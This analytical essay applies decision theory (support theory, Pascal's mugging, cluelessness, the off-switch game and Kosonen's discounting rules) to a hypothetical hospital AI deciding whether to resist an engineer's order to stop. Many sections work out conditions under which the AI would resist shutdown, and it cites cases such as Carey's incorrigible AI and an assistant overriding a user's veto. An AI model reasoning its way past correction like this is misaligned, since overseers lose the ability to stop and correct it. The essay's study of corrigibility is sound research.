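People tend to give too little weight to possibilities that nobody has named. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In one such experiment, one group gave a 58 percent chance that a death in the United States was from natural causes. Other participants gave 18 percent for cancer, 22 percent for heart attack and 33 percent for other natural causes, which adds up to 73 percent for the same event.

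Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, set out the theory's two main assumptions. Each description A has a degree of support s(A), meaning the strength of the evidence that a person sees for it. The judged probability of A against an alternative B is s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)). If A covers the possibilities A₁ and A₂ without naming them, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

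Naming the possibilities tends to raise their support, and considering each one separately tends to raise it further.

Doctors do this too. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues gave 59 junior doctors at Stanford the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" an average of 50 percent. The other half saw the same list with three more diagnoses named, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69 percent. Their average for gastroenteritis was 16 percent, compared with 31 percent in the first group.

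The higher figure could be right, since the longer list may have reminded doctors of diseases they had overlooked. But in a second experiment the estimates were clearly too high. Fifty-two physicians in Tel Aviv each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes for a man who had just had a heart attack, from dying in the hospital to living more than ten years. The average estimates were 14, 26, 55 and 69 percent. They add up to 164 percent, but should add up to 100 because exactly one of the outcomes had to happen. Having more than two alternatives seems to cause the problem, because when medical students judged only whether he would survive his hospital stay or die during it, the two averages added up to 99 percent.

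Spelling out possibilities also changed decisions. Medical students read about a woman with a fever and headache, and 32 percent recommended a brain scan when the description named five possible diagnoses, compared with 20 percent when it named only sinusitis. An AI with similar habits might resist correction more readily after spelling out 200 ways that stopping could go wrong, especially if it listed "the engineer has a good reason" as a single possibility. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities described at a similar level of detail, which would be sensible for the AI too.

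The effect doesn't always go in this direction. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, by Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, found that naming typical examples made no difference and that naming atypical ones lowered the estimate. For example, people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai, found in four experiments with 1,115 participants that people gave higher probabilities to descriptions with diverse examples than to ones with similar examples. People thought a traveler more likely to visit "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city" than "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". The hospital AI's stories are far-fetched but varied, so it is hard to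 say whether listing them would raise or lower a person's estimate of the total.

### Whether language models' probabilities add up

An AI built on a language model may not share these habits, and several studies from 2026 have tested whether such models give consistent probabilities. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers fixed questions with probabilities instead of text. For each of 160 items, exactly one of three labels applied. When the researchers asked about each label separately, Jev's three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 items. For the language model Qwen3.8-27B, the total was too low, at 0.71, when the researchers calculated probabilities from the first word of its answer.

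Both models also gave "either A or B" a lower probability than the sum of their probabilities for A and B. The difference was 0.137 for Jev and 0.041 for Qwen. This resembles the human pattern, but neither model gave an event a higher probability when the question spelled it out. Both rated "A or B" slightly below "not C", although the two meant the same thing.

Some models even give a disjunction a lower probability than one of its parts. Noh, Hong and Kang (2026), in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, tested models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. Asked where a guitar was in relation to a dog, one model gave the correct answer, "upper left", a probability of 0.98. When the researchers merged that option with "bottom right", the model gave the combined option only 0.31. Across 3,427 merged options, it gave them on average 11.5 percentage points less than the sum of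 their parts, and in 31 percent of cases at least 5 points less than the likeliest part alone. Larger models of the same family did better, but the largest still fell short by 5.4 points. Regrouping the options shifted the smallest model's answers by 14.8 points, and training on regrouped versions of the questions cut that shift to 5.8.

The best general-purpose models are much more consistent. Under the law of total probability, the chance of an event is the sum, over every possible background condition, of the condition's chance times the event's chance given that condition. An AI would use this law to calculate the probability of a pool from the probability of a shared premise. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) had seven models estimate the chance of an event directly, then asked them separately for the numbers needed to calculate it. The direct answers differed from the calculated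 ones by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were less consistent, and remained so when Potash reworded the questions. In every model, larger inconsistencies went with less accurate answers, so an overseer could use them as a warning sign without knowing the right answer.

These results are weak evidence about probabilities as small as the hospital AI's. Potash used only events with a true probability between 10 and 90 percent, and a discrepancy of 1.5 percentage points is 1,500 times the AI's threshold. Jev gives its probabilities to two decimal places, and none of its answers to yes-or-no questions in Li and colleagues' study was below 0.01. If it gave 0.01 for each of the 200 hypotheses, the probabilities would add up to 2.

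Asking a model for the probability of a long disjunction therefore seems unwise, and adding up its answers about the parts may be no better when each part is so improbable. If the hospital has records of interrupted transfers, the AI could use those to estimate the total. Tversky and Koehler found that people's estimates for the parts came closer to summing to their estimate for the whole when they judged frequencies instead of probabilities, but nobody seems to have checked whether this holds for language models when the probabilities are around one in a million.

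## Whether opposing hypotheses cancel out

All 200 hypotheses on the hospital AI's list favor resisting the order to stop. But the AI can also imagine rival hypotheses, which are ones that would make resisting correction much worse than accepting it if they were true. Its values may be wrong, for instance because its training taught it to care more about finishing transfers than about patients. Someone may have deceived it. For example, an intruder may have set up the transfer to steal the records, then warned the AI about scrambled doses so that it would ignore the engineer. Or the last step of the transfer may erase the old database, so that nobody could undo a mistake.

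The AI can net the two kinds of hypothesis by subtracting the expected losses on the rivals from the expected gains on the override-favoring hypotheses. Suppose it thinks of 200 rivals, each with a one-in-a-million probability and each making resisting 1,000,000 units worse, and no two of the 400 hypotheses can be true together. The rivals' expected losses total 200 units, which cancels the 200 units of expected gain from the original hypotheses. That leaves the ordinary case, where resisting loses about 50 units, so the AI accepts the order without needing a threshold.

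### The many-muggers defense

Hiller and Hasan think that this kind of matching saves Pascal from handing over his wallet. When the mugger and his boss have almost persuaded him, a stranger asks what might happen if he refuses. One of the mugger's companions might give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing. The mugger calls this outlandish, but he had argued earlier that nothing possible should have a probability of zero.

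The stranger's argument runs as follows:

1. Pascal's calculation has to include what might happen if he keeps the wallet as well as what might happen if he gives it up.
2. The mugger has made one improbable reward salient, in the sense that Pascal has entered it in his calculation. Pascal has entered nothing comparable on the side of refusing.
3. For every improbable reward for giving up the wallet, there is an equally probable and equally valuable one for keeping it.
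4. Pascal may therefore leave out both sets of rewards, and all that remains is the cost of losing the wallet.

The mugger objects to the third step because he has given his word, which should count for something. Pascal answers that any story that breaks the laws of nature is about as improbable as any other. The stranger concedes that this can't be quite right, because a story that combines two independent unlikely events must be less likely than either one. He suggests looking for pairs of outcomes instead. The wallet might grow wings and land in the mugger's sink if he takes it home, or in Pascal's sink if Pascal keeps it, and as far as anyone can tell the chances are the same. The stranger says that, taking all such outcomes together, Pascal has no reason to give one set a higher expected value than the other. If he did have a reason, maybe he should pay.

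Under this defense, a low probability alone never justifies ignoring something. Pascal is right to count the slight risk that driving his car will make the world worse, because the drive is more likely to do harm than good.

The defense comes from an old objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs every finite cost. Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could reason the same way (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Pascal's Wager*). Cargile's *Pascal's Wager* (1966) showed how easily the possible gods multiply, since for each real number x there could be a god who likes contemplating x more than anything else. Hiller and Hasan cite Cargile together with Ian Hacking, whose 1972 article *The Logic of Pascal's Wager* accepted that the wager's conclusion follows from its premises. Critics can still dispute the premises,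 including the assumption that there is only one god to consider. The closest example of an opposing hypothesis is Martin's "perverse master", a god who punishes people for wagering on him and rewards those who don't (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Pascal's Wager*).

Defenders of the wager reply that some gods are more probable than others. Jordan would dismiss outlandish gods with no tradition behind them. Pasternack, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, argues that the wager's own presuppositions exclude many "cooked-up" gods. The hospital AI should also be suspicious of opposing hypotheses that it invents just to balance its list. If records show that interrupted transfers sometimes corrupt drug doses, the AI can't cancel that evidence just by adding the hypothesis that finishing the transfer will corrupt them.

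### Slicing up a large risk

The mugger raises another objection, a version of the disjunction problem. He might knock Pascal out in ten seconds plus one quadrillionth of a second, or plus two quadrillionths, and so on, and each of these is perhaps less likely than his keeping his promise. If Pascal ignores the promise, the mugger suggests, he needn't worry about the blow either.

Pascal replies that his overall chance of being knocked out is smaller if he moves away, and takes several quick steps back. The mugger objects that each slice is still negligible, and that Pascal can't say the slices matter only when he adds them up, because he should be able to assess each possibility independently.

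The stranger agrees with the mugger about this but gives a different answer. Each slice alone is a reason for Pascal to move, because the danger in it is lower if he moves away than if he stays. No matching slice has him knocked out because he moved away. The promise of bliss is different, because keeping the wallet might bring the same reward.

This answer works because it doesn't use a threshold. The expected harm from staying is

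Σ (P(blow in slice i | stay) − P(blow in slice i | move)) × harm,

and, as in any expected utility calculation, the sum is the same however many slices there are. Pascal can therefore assess the slices one at a time and still reach the right decision.

An agent with a threshold can't use this reply. Slicing makes the differences between the two acts as small as the probabilities, so they would all fall below the threshold unless the agent first added the slices together, which is pooling. Hiller and Hasan therefore replace the threshold, and their reply doesn't repair separate discounting.

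Their own defense also brings back a kind of pooling. Whether Pascal may ignore the mugger's promise depends on what else might happen to him, and once the stranger stops looking for individual pairs of opposing hypotheses, Pascal has to compare two totals. The mugger could complain that this isn't independent assessment either. But comparing totals causes less trouble than using a threshold, because the totals don't depend on how the possibilities are divided up.

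For the hospital AI, the test depends on whether each hypothesis has a counterpart. The stolen-password hypothesis may have one, since an intruder could have started the transfer as easily as ordered it to stop. The scrambled-doses hypothesis is more like the blow from the mugger. A half-finished transfer can mix up old and new records in a way that a finished one can't, so stopping increases the danger for every drug. If all 200 hypotheses were like this and no other rivals offset them, the AI would have to count them all under the many-muggers defense, and it would resist correction.

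### Differences that remain

Yudkowsky considered a defense of this kind in *Pascal's Mugging* and thought it worked only for infinite rewards. One infinity is as large as another, so it is easy to say that a god who rewards believers cancels out a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven. If the rewards are finite, the two cancel only if their probabilities match as well, and the stakes multiply any difference between those probabilities.

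Duncan (2018), in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, works out how small a difference would matter. He first argues that infinite rewards are a poor way to model heaven. Suppose someone offers a choice of two lottery tickets. In both lotteries, an official draws one marble from a million, of which 999,999 are black and one is white. The first ticket wins if the marble is black and the second wins if it is white. The first is obviously better, but if the prize is infinite, both have the same infinite expected value. Duncan therefore gives salvation an extremely large finite value, H. Christian belief then has a higher expected utility than non-belief when

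p_c − p_s > f ÷ H.

Here p_c is the probability of a god who saves only Christians, p_s is the probability of one who saves only skeptics, and f is the finite total of the worldly disadvantages. As H grows, the right side approaches zero, so the slightest difference between p_c and p_s is enough to settle the choice.

A similar condition applies to correction. Suppose that every hypothesis on either side has the same stakes, G, and that resisting otherwise costs C. As long as the hypotheses are improbable and no two can be true together, the AI should resist when, approximately,

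P(some override-favoring hypothesis) − P(some rival) > C ÷ G.

For the hospital AI, the right side is 50 ÷ 1,000,000, or 1 in 20,000. If a billion units were at stake on each side, it would be 1 in 20 million. The two sides don't need to match perfectly, but they have to match more closely as the stakes rise.

Readers of Yudkowsky's post disagreed about whether the mugger's threat makes one outcome more likely than its opposite. One pointed out that typing "QWERTYUIOP" could cause a near-infinity of deaths outside a simulated world, but could just as easily prevent them, so nobody has a reason to avoid typing it. Another answered that the mugger has said what he will do, and people keep their word more often than chance. A third doubted that this applies to someone who claims not to be a person in the ordinary sense, or who opened the conversation with an outrageous lie.

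Duncan accepts that a slight difference in probability would decide the wager but denies that anyone can tell which god it favors. He considers scripture very weak evidence for the god who favors Christians. On the other side, if a god has provided too little evidence, it seems less unjust for that god to reward people who withhold belief for that reason than to reward people who believe anyway. Both gods are so improbable that he doubts anyone could weigh these points and judge whether one was 0.001 percent more likely than the other. He concludes that the wager is indeterminate.

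That is enough to defeat an argument for the claim that people are rationally required to believe. It is less useful to an AI that has to either stop or carry on. If the AI can't estimate the difference between the two sides, it might treat that difference as zero, but it would need some reason to think they balance.

### Balanced evidence and conflicting evidence

*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) explains when there is such a reason. Suppose someone helps an old lady across the road. This slightly delays other people's journeys, which affects who meets whom and which children they conceive, and one of those children might be an ancestor of a murderous dictator.

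The actual consequences of helping the old lady probably don't cancel out. If each effect adds or subtracts a fixed amount at random, the size of the total tends to grow with the square root of the number of effects. But the expected consequences can still cancel. For every story in which helping her leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. The expected value of these distant effects is therefore zero, so the decision depends on the benefit to her.

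This reasoning needs a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favors none of them. The principle contradicts itself if it is applied without limits. Suppose someone knows only that a book's cover has a single color. Dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives red a probability of 1/2, but listing n colors gives it 1/n. Greaves concludes that only restricted versions of the principle can be true, and admits that nobody yet knows how to state them in most cases of interest. She thinks indifference is clearly justified in the case of the old lady.

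If the hospital AI assigns probabilities by indifference, they can depend on how it lists its hypotheses, as with the person guessing the book's color. If it treats "stopping causes a disaster" and "continuing causes a disaster" as equally likely, the two sides balance. If it divides the second into wrong values, deception and an irreversible mistake, and gives all four possibilities equal probability, a disaster from continuing becomes three times as likely as one from stopping. Once the AI has the probabilities, netting gives the same result however it lists the hypotheses.

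Greaves contrasts such cases with ones where there are real reasons on each side and it is unclear how to weigh them. Giving to a charity that distributes malaria nets saves children's lives, which also affects the size of the population. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Neither set of arguments is conclusive, but that doesn't make the two conclusions equally probable. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness, and she counts even an extremely unlikely effect as relevant if the choice changes its probability in a definite way. Hiller and Hasan's stranger draws a similar distinction.

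*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. Even if the distinction holds, many of the hypotheses about correction are complex cases. For example, the evidence for "my values are wrong" comes from how developers trained and tested the AI, while the evidence for "the interrupted transfer will scramble the doses" comes from how the database works, so the two hypotheses aren't symmetric.

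In such cases, Greaves suggests, an agent might represent its uncertainty with a set of probability functions instead of a single one. She considers several rules for choosing:

- Under the liberal rule, an option is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every function in the set.
- Under the restrictive rule, an option is permissible only if no alternative has a higher expected value on any function in the set.
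- Under a third rule, it may be indeterminate whether an option is permissible.

If resisting correction does better on some functions and worse on others, the liberal rule permits the hospital AI either to resist or to accept correction, while the restrictive rule permits neither. A designer might therefore combine the liberal rule with an instruction to accept correction whenever the rule permits it. The AI would then resist only if resisting did better on every function, which is much harder to meet than a requirement that resisting do slightly better on one estimate.

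### Deferring to a human who knows more

The literature discussed so far is about people and gods, but there is also work on one rival hypothesis, that the AI's values are wrong. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues argued that an AI that is uncertain about what humans want has a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their model, a robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but doesn't know U, the action's value to her. A rational human allows the action if U is zero or more and otherwise switches the robot off.

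*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) illustrates the model with an example from Stuart Russell, one of its inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. He thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking it has an expected value of 10. If he asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that she approves, in which case the average value is 30. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

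The advantage of asking over the robot's best alternative is

Δ = min{P(U > 0) × E(U | U > 0), P(U < 0) × E(−U | U < 0)}.

For the hotel, the second term is smaller, at 0.4 × 20 = 8. This is the expected harm that Alice's veto prevents, and it equals the difference between 18 and 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this advantage is never negative if the human is rational, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

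For the hospital AI, the second term is the sum of the expected losses under the rival hypotheses about its values. Discounting those hypotheses separately can undermine the argument. If the AI divided "my values are wrong" into hundreds of specific flaws and treated each one as having probability zero, it would see no harm that the engineer's veto could prevent. A designer who chose separate discounting so that the AI would ignore stories about stolen passwords might also remove its reason for deferring.

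The result also requires the human's decision to be informative. If the robot thinks she flips the switch at random, asking her is never better than its best alternative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car that is driving a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is imperfectly rational, an AI will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about her preferences, though uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee that it will.

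Neth shows how small an imperfection can be enough. Suppose Rob now thinks that the hotel's value is between −10 and 90, so booking it outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. But suppose there is also a chance ε that Alice's answer doesn't reflect what she wants, because he mishears her or because she is lying or deceiving herself. The value of asking falls to

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε,

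which is below 40 once ε is more than about 1.2 percent.

Rob would still like to hear Alice's answer if he could then do as he pleased, because free information can't make an expected utility maximizer worse off on average. But he wouldn't always defer to it. If her error rate is 2 percent, a "no" leaves him about 84 percent sure that she doesn't want the hotel, and he books it anyway because a 16 percent chance of gaining 45 units outweighs an 84 percent chance of losing 5. The hospital AI reasons the same way, with more extreme numbers.

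Rob is arguably right to ignore her if his estimates are good. But the off-switch argument was meant to keep an AI correctable without anyone having to specify its values exactly, and Neth worries that the argument now depends on specifying the AI's prior beliefs about those values. He also points out that AIs sometimes prefer to avoid information if they use sets of probabilities or give extra weight to the worst case. Greaves's suggested approach to conflicting evidence could therefore weaken this reason for consulting humans.

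*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an AI that ignores a shutdown order even though it is uncertain about human preferences. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) The AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 unit and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on the human's preferences. It correctly assigns equal probability to each preference. But in 10 percent of cases, its reward function contains a sign error, and it calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or +54. Both values exceed those of the safe action and of shutting down, so nothing the human says about her preferences can change its choice. She therefore loses 50 units in 5 percent of cases, an average loss of 2.5 units. This outweighs anything she could gain in the other cases, so the game has a negative expected value for her whatever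 she does.

If the programmers hard-code the AI to shut down on command, the human can ask for the safe action, shut the AI down if it disobeys, and get 0.9 units on average. But the problem returns if the AI can avoid situations where the shutdown command works. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that the AI has no incentive to remove.

Carey's AI has the right probabilities for the human's preferences, but it never considers the rival hypothesis that its reward function contains a mistake, which has a true probability of 10 percent. Hiller and Hasan's stranger could tell Pascal which possibilities he had overlooked. An AI with this kind of flaw might be unable to use such advice, because it would judge the advice with the same reward function.

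### Why one side may outweigh the other

In many cases, there is good reason to expect the hypotheses that favor stopping to have the higher total probability. The order to stop is evidence for them because it raises the probability of every fault the engineer might have noticed. Many hypotheses that favor overriding the order also need an explanation of why she gave it without knowing or caring about the danger.

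A long list of reasons to resist could also be a sign of a fault in the AI. An AI that cared too much about finishing its task would probably find such reasons more easily than reasons to stop. The list should then make the AI somewhat more confident that its values are wrong, unless it searched equally hard for reasons to stop.

Irreversibility usually counts against resisting as well. The engineer can restart a halted transfer, but an AI that disables its off switch prevents her from correcting this mistake and any later ones. Neth's example is an AI that turns the sky permanently orange as a side effect of stopping climate change, without asking anyone. But stopping can also be irreversible, if patients die from the wrong doses.

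There are also reasons the override-favoring side could be larger. The AI may know something the engineer doesn't, such as which records it has half-written. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports a result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even an AI with the right values to resist being shut down. The engineer may also be tired or confused. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Milli and colleagues showing that when a human isn't perfectly rational, an AI that acts on her underlying preferences can do better than one that follows her literal instructions. And if developers have tested the AI's values thoroughly but never tested an interrupted transfer, stopping may be more dangerous than continuing.

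When an engineer whose identity the AI can check gives a routine order, the rival hypotheses seem likely to carry more weight, because a single piece of evidence supports so many of them. The AI could often improve its estimate by telling her what it knows about the half-written records and seeing whether she repeats the order. If she does, the hypotheses that depend on her not knowing about the records become less probable.

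## Threshold rules that pool by size of gain or loss

When an AI's list contains both override-favoring hypotheses and rivals, the AI has to decide whether to apply its discounting threshold to each side before netting them or to net them first and then apply the threshold. The order may determine whether the AI stops.

Three variations on the hospital AI's list illustrate this. The threshold is still 1 in 100,000, each hypothesis has a probability of 1 in a million, and at most one can be true. If none is true, resisting is 50 units worse than accepting.

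- Case B is the balanced list from before, with 200 gains and 200 losses of 1,000,000 units each. The two sides cancel and the AI accepts correction.
- Case C has the same 200 override-favoring hypotheses but only five rivals, each with a loss of 100,000,000 units. One rival might be that the last step of the transfer wipes the records of every hospital on the network.
- Case D is case C with the gains and losses swapped. Five override-favoring hypotheses have gains of 100,000,000 units each, and 200 rivals have losses of 1,000,000 units each.

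In case C, the expected gain from resisting is still 200 units, but the five rivals have an expected loss of 500. The value of resisting under expected utility theory is therefore

200 − 500 − 50 = −350 units,

and the AI should accept. In case D, it is 500 − 200 − 50 = +250, and the AI should resist.

If the AI pools by direction, it tests all the override-favoring hypotheses as one group and all the rivals as another. In case C, the first group has a probability of 200 in a million and passes. The rivals have a combined probability of 5 in a million, half the threshold, so the AI drops them. That leaves 200 − 50 = +150 units, and the AI resists.

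Pooling by direction is a crude rule, and Kosonen's thesis contains two more careful ones, both meant for people facing gambles.

### Stochastic discounting

Naive discounting compares the threshold with the probability of each exact outcome. Kosonen's stochastic discounting uses the probability of doing at least this well, or at least this badly. In its baseline version, the AI measures every possible result of resisting against what would have happened if it had accepted, and works with the differences:

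1. List the possible gains from smallest to largest: g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on.
2. Multiply g₁ by the probability of gaining at least g₁.
3. Multiply the next increase, g₂ − g₁, by the probability of gaining at least g₂, and continue up the list.
4. Stop before the first gain for which this probability is below the threshold.
5. Do the same for losses, and subtract their total from the total for gains.

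The gains therefore contribute

P(gain ≥ g₁) × g₁ + P(gain ≥ g₂) × (g₂ − g₁) + … + P(gain ≥ gₘ) × (gₘ − gₘ₋₁),

where gₘ is the largest gain that passes the test. If the AI never had to stop, this sum would equal the ordinary expected gain. Stopping at gₘ has the same effect as rounding every larger gain down to gₘ.

Small differences between gains no longer matter, because the rule adds up the chances of all gains at or above a given level. On the list where merging by equal value failed, the 200 gains run from 1,000,001 to 1,000,200 units. The chance of gaining at least 1,000,191 units is exactly 10 in a million, which meets the threshold. The AI rounds the nine larger gains down to that figure and, with no rivals on the list, still values resisting at about +150. It treats the nine largest gains as equal to the tenth largest however far apart the gains are.

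Rounding down also protects the agent from Pascal's mugging. The earlier agent has two possible prizes, one unit and ten million units, each slightly too improbable to count alone. The chance of winning at least one unit is 1 in 750,000, which is above the agent's threshold of one in a million, but the chance of winning ten million is below it. Under stochastic discounting, the agent therefore treats both prizes as worth one unit.

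Kosonen breaks ties by ordinary expected utility, which solves the pair of prospects that was a problem for naive discounting. Each prospect has a 51 percent chance of at least $10, and in both the chance of $100 is below the 3 percent threshold. Both are therefore worth $5.10, and the tiebreaker favors the one that is never worse.

Another version of the rule uses final outcomes instead of gains and losses. Kosonen compares a sure $1 with a gamble that usually pays $10 but has a 1 percent chance of losing $1,000, for an agent with a threshold of 2 percent. Someone with no money ignores the loss and gambles under either version. Someone with $2,000 is certain to have at least $1,000 left, so the final-outcome version counts the loss in full. The gamble is then worth about $1,999.90, less than the $2,001 from taking the sure dollar. The gains-and-losses version recommends the gamble however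 much money the person has.

For correction, accepting is the natural baseline. If accepting and resisting are the only options, using resisting as the baseline instead changes nothing, because it only turns each gain into an equal loss and vice versa. With three or more options, the choice of baseline can matter a lot.

### Tail discounting

Tail discounting orders the possible outcomes from worst to best and removes some probability from each end. In Kosonen's version, the amount removed from each end equals the threshold. The agent then scales up the remaining probabilities so they add up to one and calculates the expected utility.

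For the original list without rivals, the upper slice removes 10 of the 200 chances in a million of a large gain. The lower slice comes out of the ordinary case, where removing it makes almost no difference. Resisting is then worth about 190 − 50 = +140 units. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) describes a simpler version that removes a result only if the chance of doing at least that well, or at least that badly, is below the threshold. That version would remove none of the gains here, so resisting would be worth about +150 units.

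*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) applies similar trimming to an agent, FROBO, that is unsure which ethical theory is right. FROBO gives deontology (ethics based on duties) a credence of only 1 percent. But deontology's scores for FROBO's options are so far apart that they determine which of two rooms FROBO enters when it maximizes the expected score. If FROBO first trims extreme scores with low credence, it enters the other room. The article finds that trimming only partially avoids fanaticism.

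### Five rivals against 200 hypotheses

For each rule, the table gives the approximate value, in units, of resisting correction relative to accepting it. "One pool" means that the AI adds the probabilities of all the hypotheses on both sides and compares the total with the threshold.

| Rule | Case B | Case C | Case D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, no threshold | −50 (accept) | −350 (accept) | +250 (resist) |
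| Separate discounting | −50 (accept) | −50 (accept) | −50 (accept) |
| Pooling by direction | −50 (accept) | +150 (resist) | −250 (accept) |
| One pool | −50 (accept) | −350 (accept) | +250 (resist) |
| Stochastic discounting | −50 (accept) | +150 (resist) | −250 (accept) |
| Tail discounting | −50 (accept) | +140 (resist) | −240 (accept) |

In case C, Kosonen's rules make the same mistake as pooling by direction. Under stochastic discounting, the chance of losing 100,000,000 units is 5 in a million, so the AI rounds that loss down to the next one on the list, 50 units, and treats wiping the records of every hospital on the network as an ordinary delay. Tail discounting drops the five rivals because they fall in the lower slice it cuts off.

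The rivals have the largest expected effect in the calculation, but the AI ignores them while counting 200 hypotheses with less than half that effect. It would still ignore them if the losses were a thousand times larger, or if there were nine such rivals instead of five, with an expected loss of 900 units. A tenth rival would bring their combined probability up to the threshold, and the value of resisting under stochastic discounting would fall from +150 to about −850.

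Choosing a different threshold may not help. Under stochastic discounting, any threshold above 5 in a million and no higher than 200 in a million makes the AI resist in case C. Buffon's 1 in 10,000 and Condorcet's 1 in 144,768 are both in that range. Monton's is low enough for the AI to count both sides, but it would also let in most of the stories the threshold was supposed to exclude.

In case D, the AI makes the reverse mistake. It drops the five large gains, counts the 200 smaller losses and accepts correction, although resisting has the higher expected utility. A designer who mainly wants the AI to stay correctable might not mind this, but the same rule makes the AI resist in case C.

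When every hypothesis is equally improbable, these rules favor the side with more hypotheses. More generally, they favor the side with the higher total probability, even if the other side has higher stakes. This is worrying if the AI finds reasons to resist more easily than reasons to stop, because a long list of moderate dangers from stopping could outweigh a few much greater dangers from continuing.

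A defender of thresholds could reply that this isn't a mistake, because a chance of 5 in a million is negligible and negligible chances should be ignored whatever the stakes. This reply is consistent, but it undermines much of the reason for wanting a threshold in an AI, because improbable stories still determine whether the AI stops in case C.

### Netting before discounting

The one-pool rule gets case C right because the two sides offset each other before any hypothesis is discarded. The 205 hypotheses have a combined probability of 205 in a million, which is above the threshold, so the AI counts them all and arrives at −350.

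Unfortunately, once the pool has passed the threshold, the AI has to count anything else that someone adds to it. Suppose a stranger tells the AI that obeying the order would cause a loss of a trillion units, and the AI gives this story a probability of one in a billion. The story would have failed the threshold on its own, but as part of the pool it adds 1,000 units to the expected gain from resisting. This changes the result in case C from −350 to +650, which favors resisting.

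Pooling by direction also gives no protection against the stranger's story, because the override-favoring pool in case C is already above the threshold. Stochastic discounting limits the story's effect to a thousandth of a unit by rounding the trillion units down to 1,000,000. It handles the stranger best, but it ignores the five rivals, which pooling by direction counts.

A lower threshold could exclude the stranger's story and keep the rivals, because the rivals are 5,000 times as probable. But the difficulty would return if the rivals were less probable and correspondingly more harmful.

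The designer could instead use two thresholds, a low one for losses from resisting and a high one for gains. With 1 in a million for losses and 1 in 1,000 for gains, stochastic discounting would make the AI accept correction in all three cases. This might be a sensible precaution, but it builds in a preference for accepting correction and is no longer just a view about which probabilities are negligible. It would also let a stranger stop the AI with a story so improbable that the AI would ignore it if it favored continuing.

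### Kosonen's money pump

Both of Kosonen's rules violate Independence, an axiom of expected utility theory. Under Independence, someone who prefers X to Y should also prefer a lottery that gives X with some probability and Z otherwise to one that gives Y with the same probability and Z otherwise.

Kosonen's counterexample uses a threshold of 2 percent and a gamble with an even chance of winning $1 or losing $1,000,000. The agent prefers getting nothing to taking the gamble. Now suppose the agent has a 98 percent chance of receiving $1 whatever it chooses, and a 2 percent chance of getting whichever it chose beforehand, the gamble or nothing. Choosing the gamble gives a 99 percent chance of $1 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1,000,000. The chance of the loss is now below the threshold, so stochastic discounting values this lottery at $0.99. Choosing nothing gives a 98 percent chance of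 $1, worth $0.98. The agent therefore chooses the gamble, and would still do so if the possible loss were a trillion dollars.

This reversal makes a money pump possible. According to Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*, a money-pump argument is meant to show that agents who violate a supposed requirement of rationality would sometimes pay for something they could have kept for free, even though they knew in advance what choices they would face.

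In Kosonen's pump, the agent begins with a ticket for the lottery containing the gamble. A trader offers to replace it with an identical ticket for a small fee. If the agent refuses and the 2 percent chance comes up, the trader will let the agent exchange the gamble for nothing. The agent foresees that it would make this exchange, so refusing the first offer means taking the lottery worth $0.98. The replacement ticket is worth $0.99 minus the fee. If the fee is half a cent, the agent pays it and ends up half a cent poorer than if it had refused both offers.

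The baseline version sometimes avoids choosing the option with the fee. If the original ticket is the baseline, refusing the first offer means a 1 percent chance of being a million dollars better off and a 1 percent chance of being a dollar worse off. The agent ignores both chances and refuses because of the tiebreaker. But if the agent doesn't own the ticket at the start and the trader only offers it, Kosonen finds that the agent again chooses the option with the fee.

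One reply is that a rational agent should make a plan and keep to it, a policy called resolute choice. A resolute agent would decide at the start to refuse both offers and would never pay the fee. Kosonen objects that if the 2 percent chance came up, this agent would have to take an even chance of losing $1,000,000 for the sake of a dollar, when it could have been certain of neither gaining nor losing anything. With other numbers, keeping to the plan would mean accepting an almost certain loss.

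Other policies do no better:

- An agent that chooses whatever looks best now, without considering its later choices, avoids this pump. But it loses money in a reversed version.
- An agent that refuses to pay for any plan it could keep for free can still end up paying two fees for a plan that was available for one.
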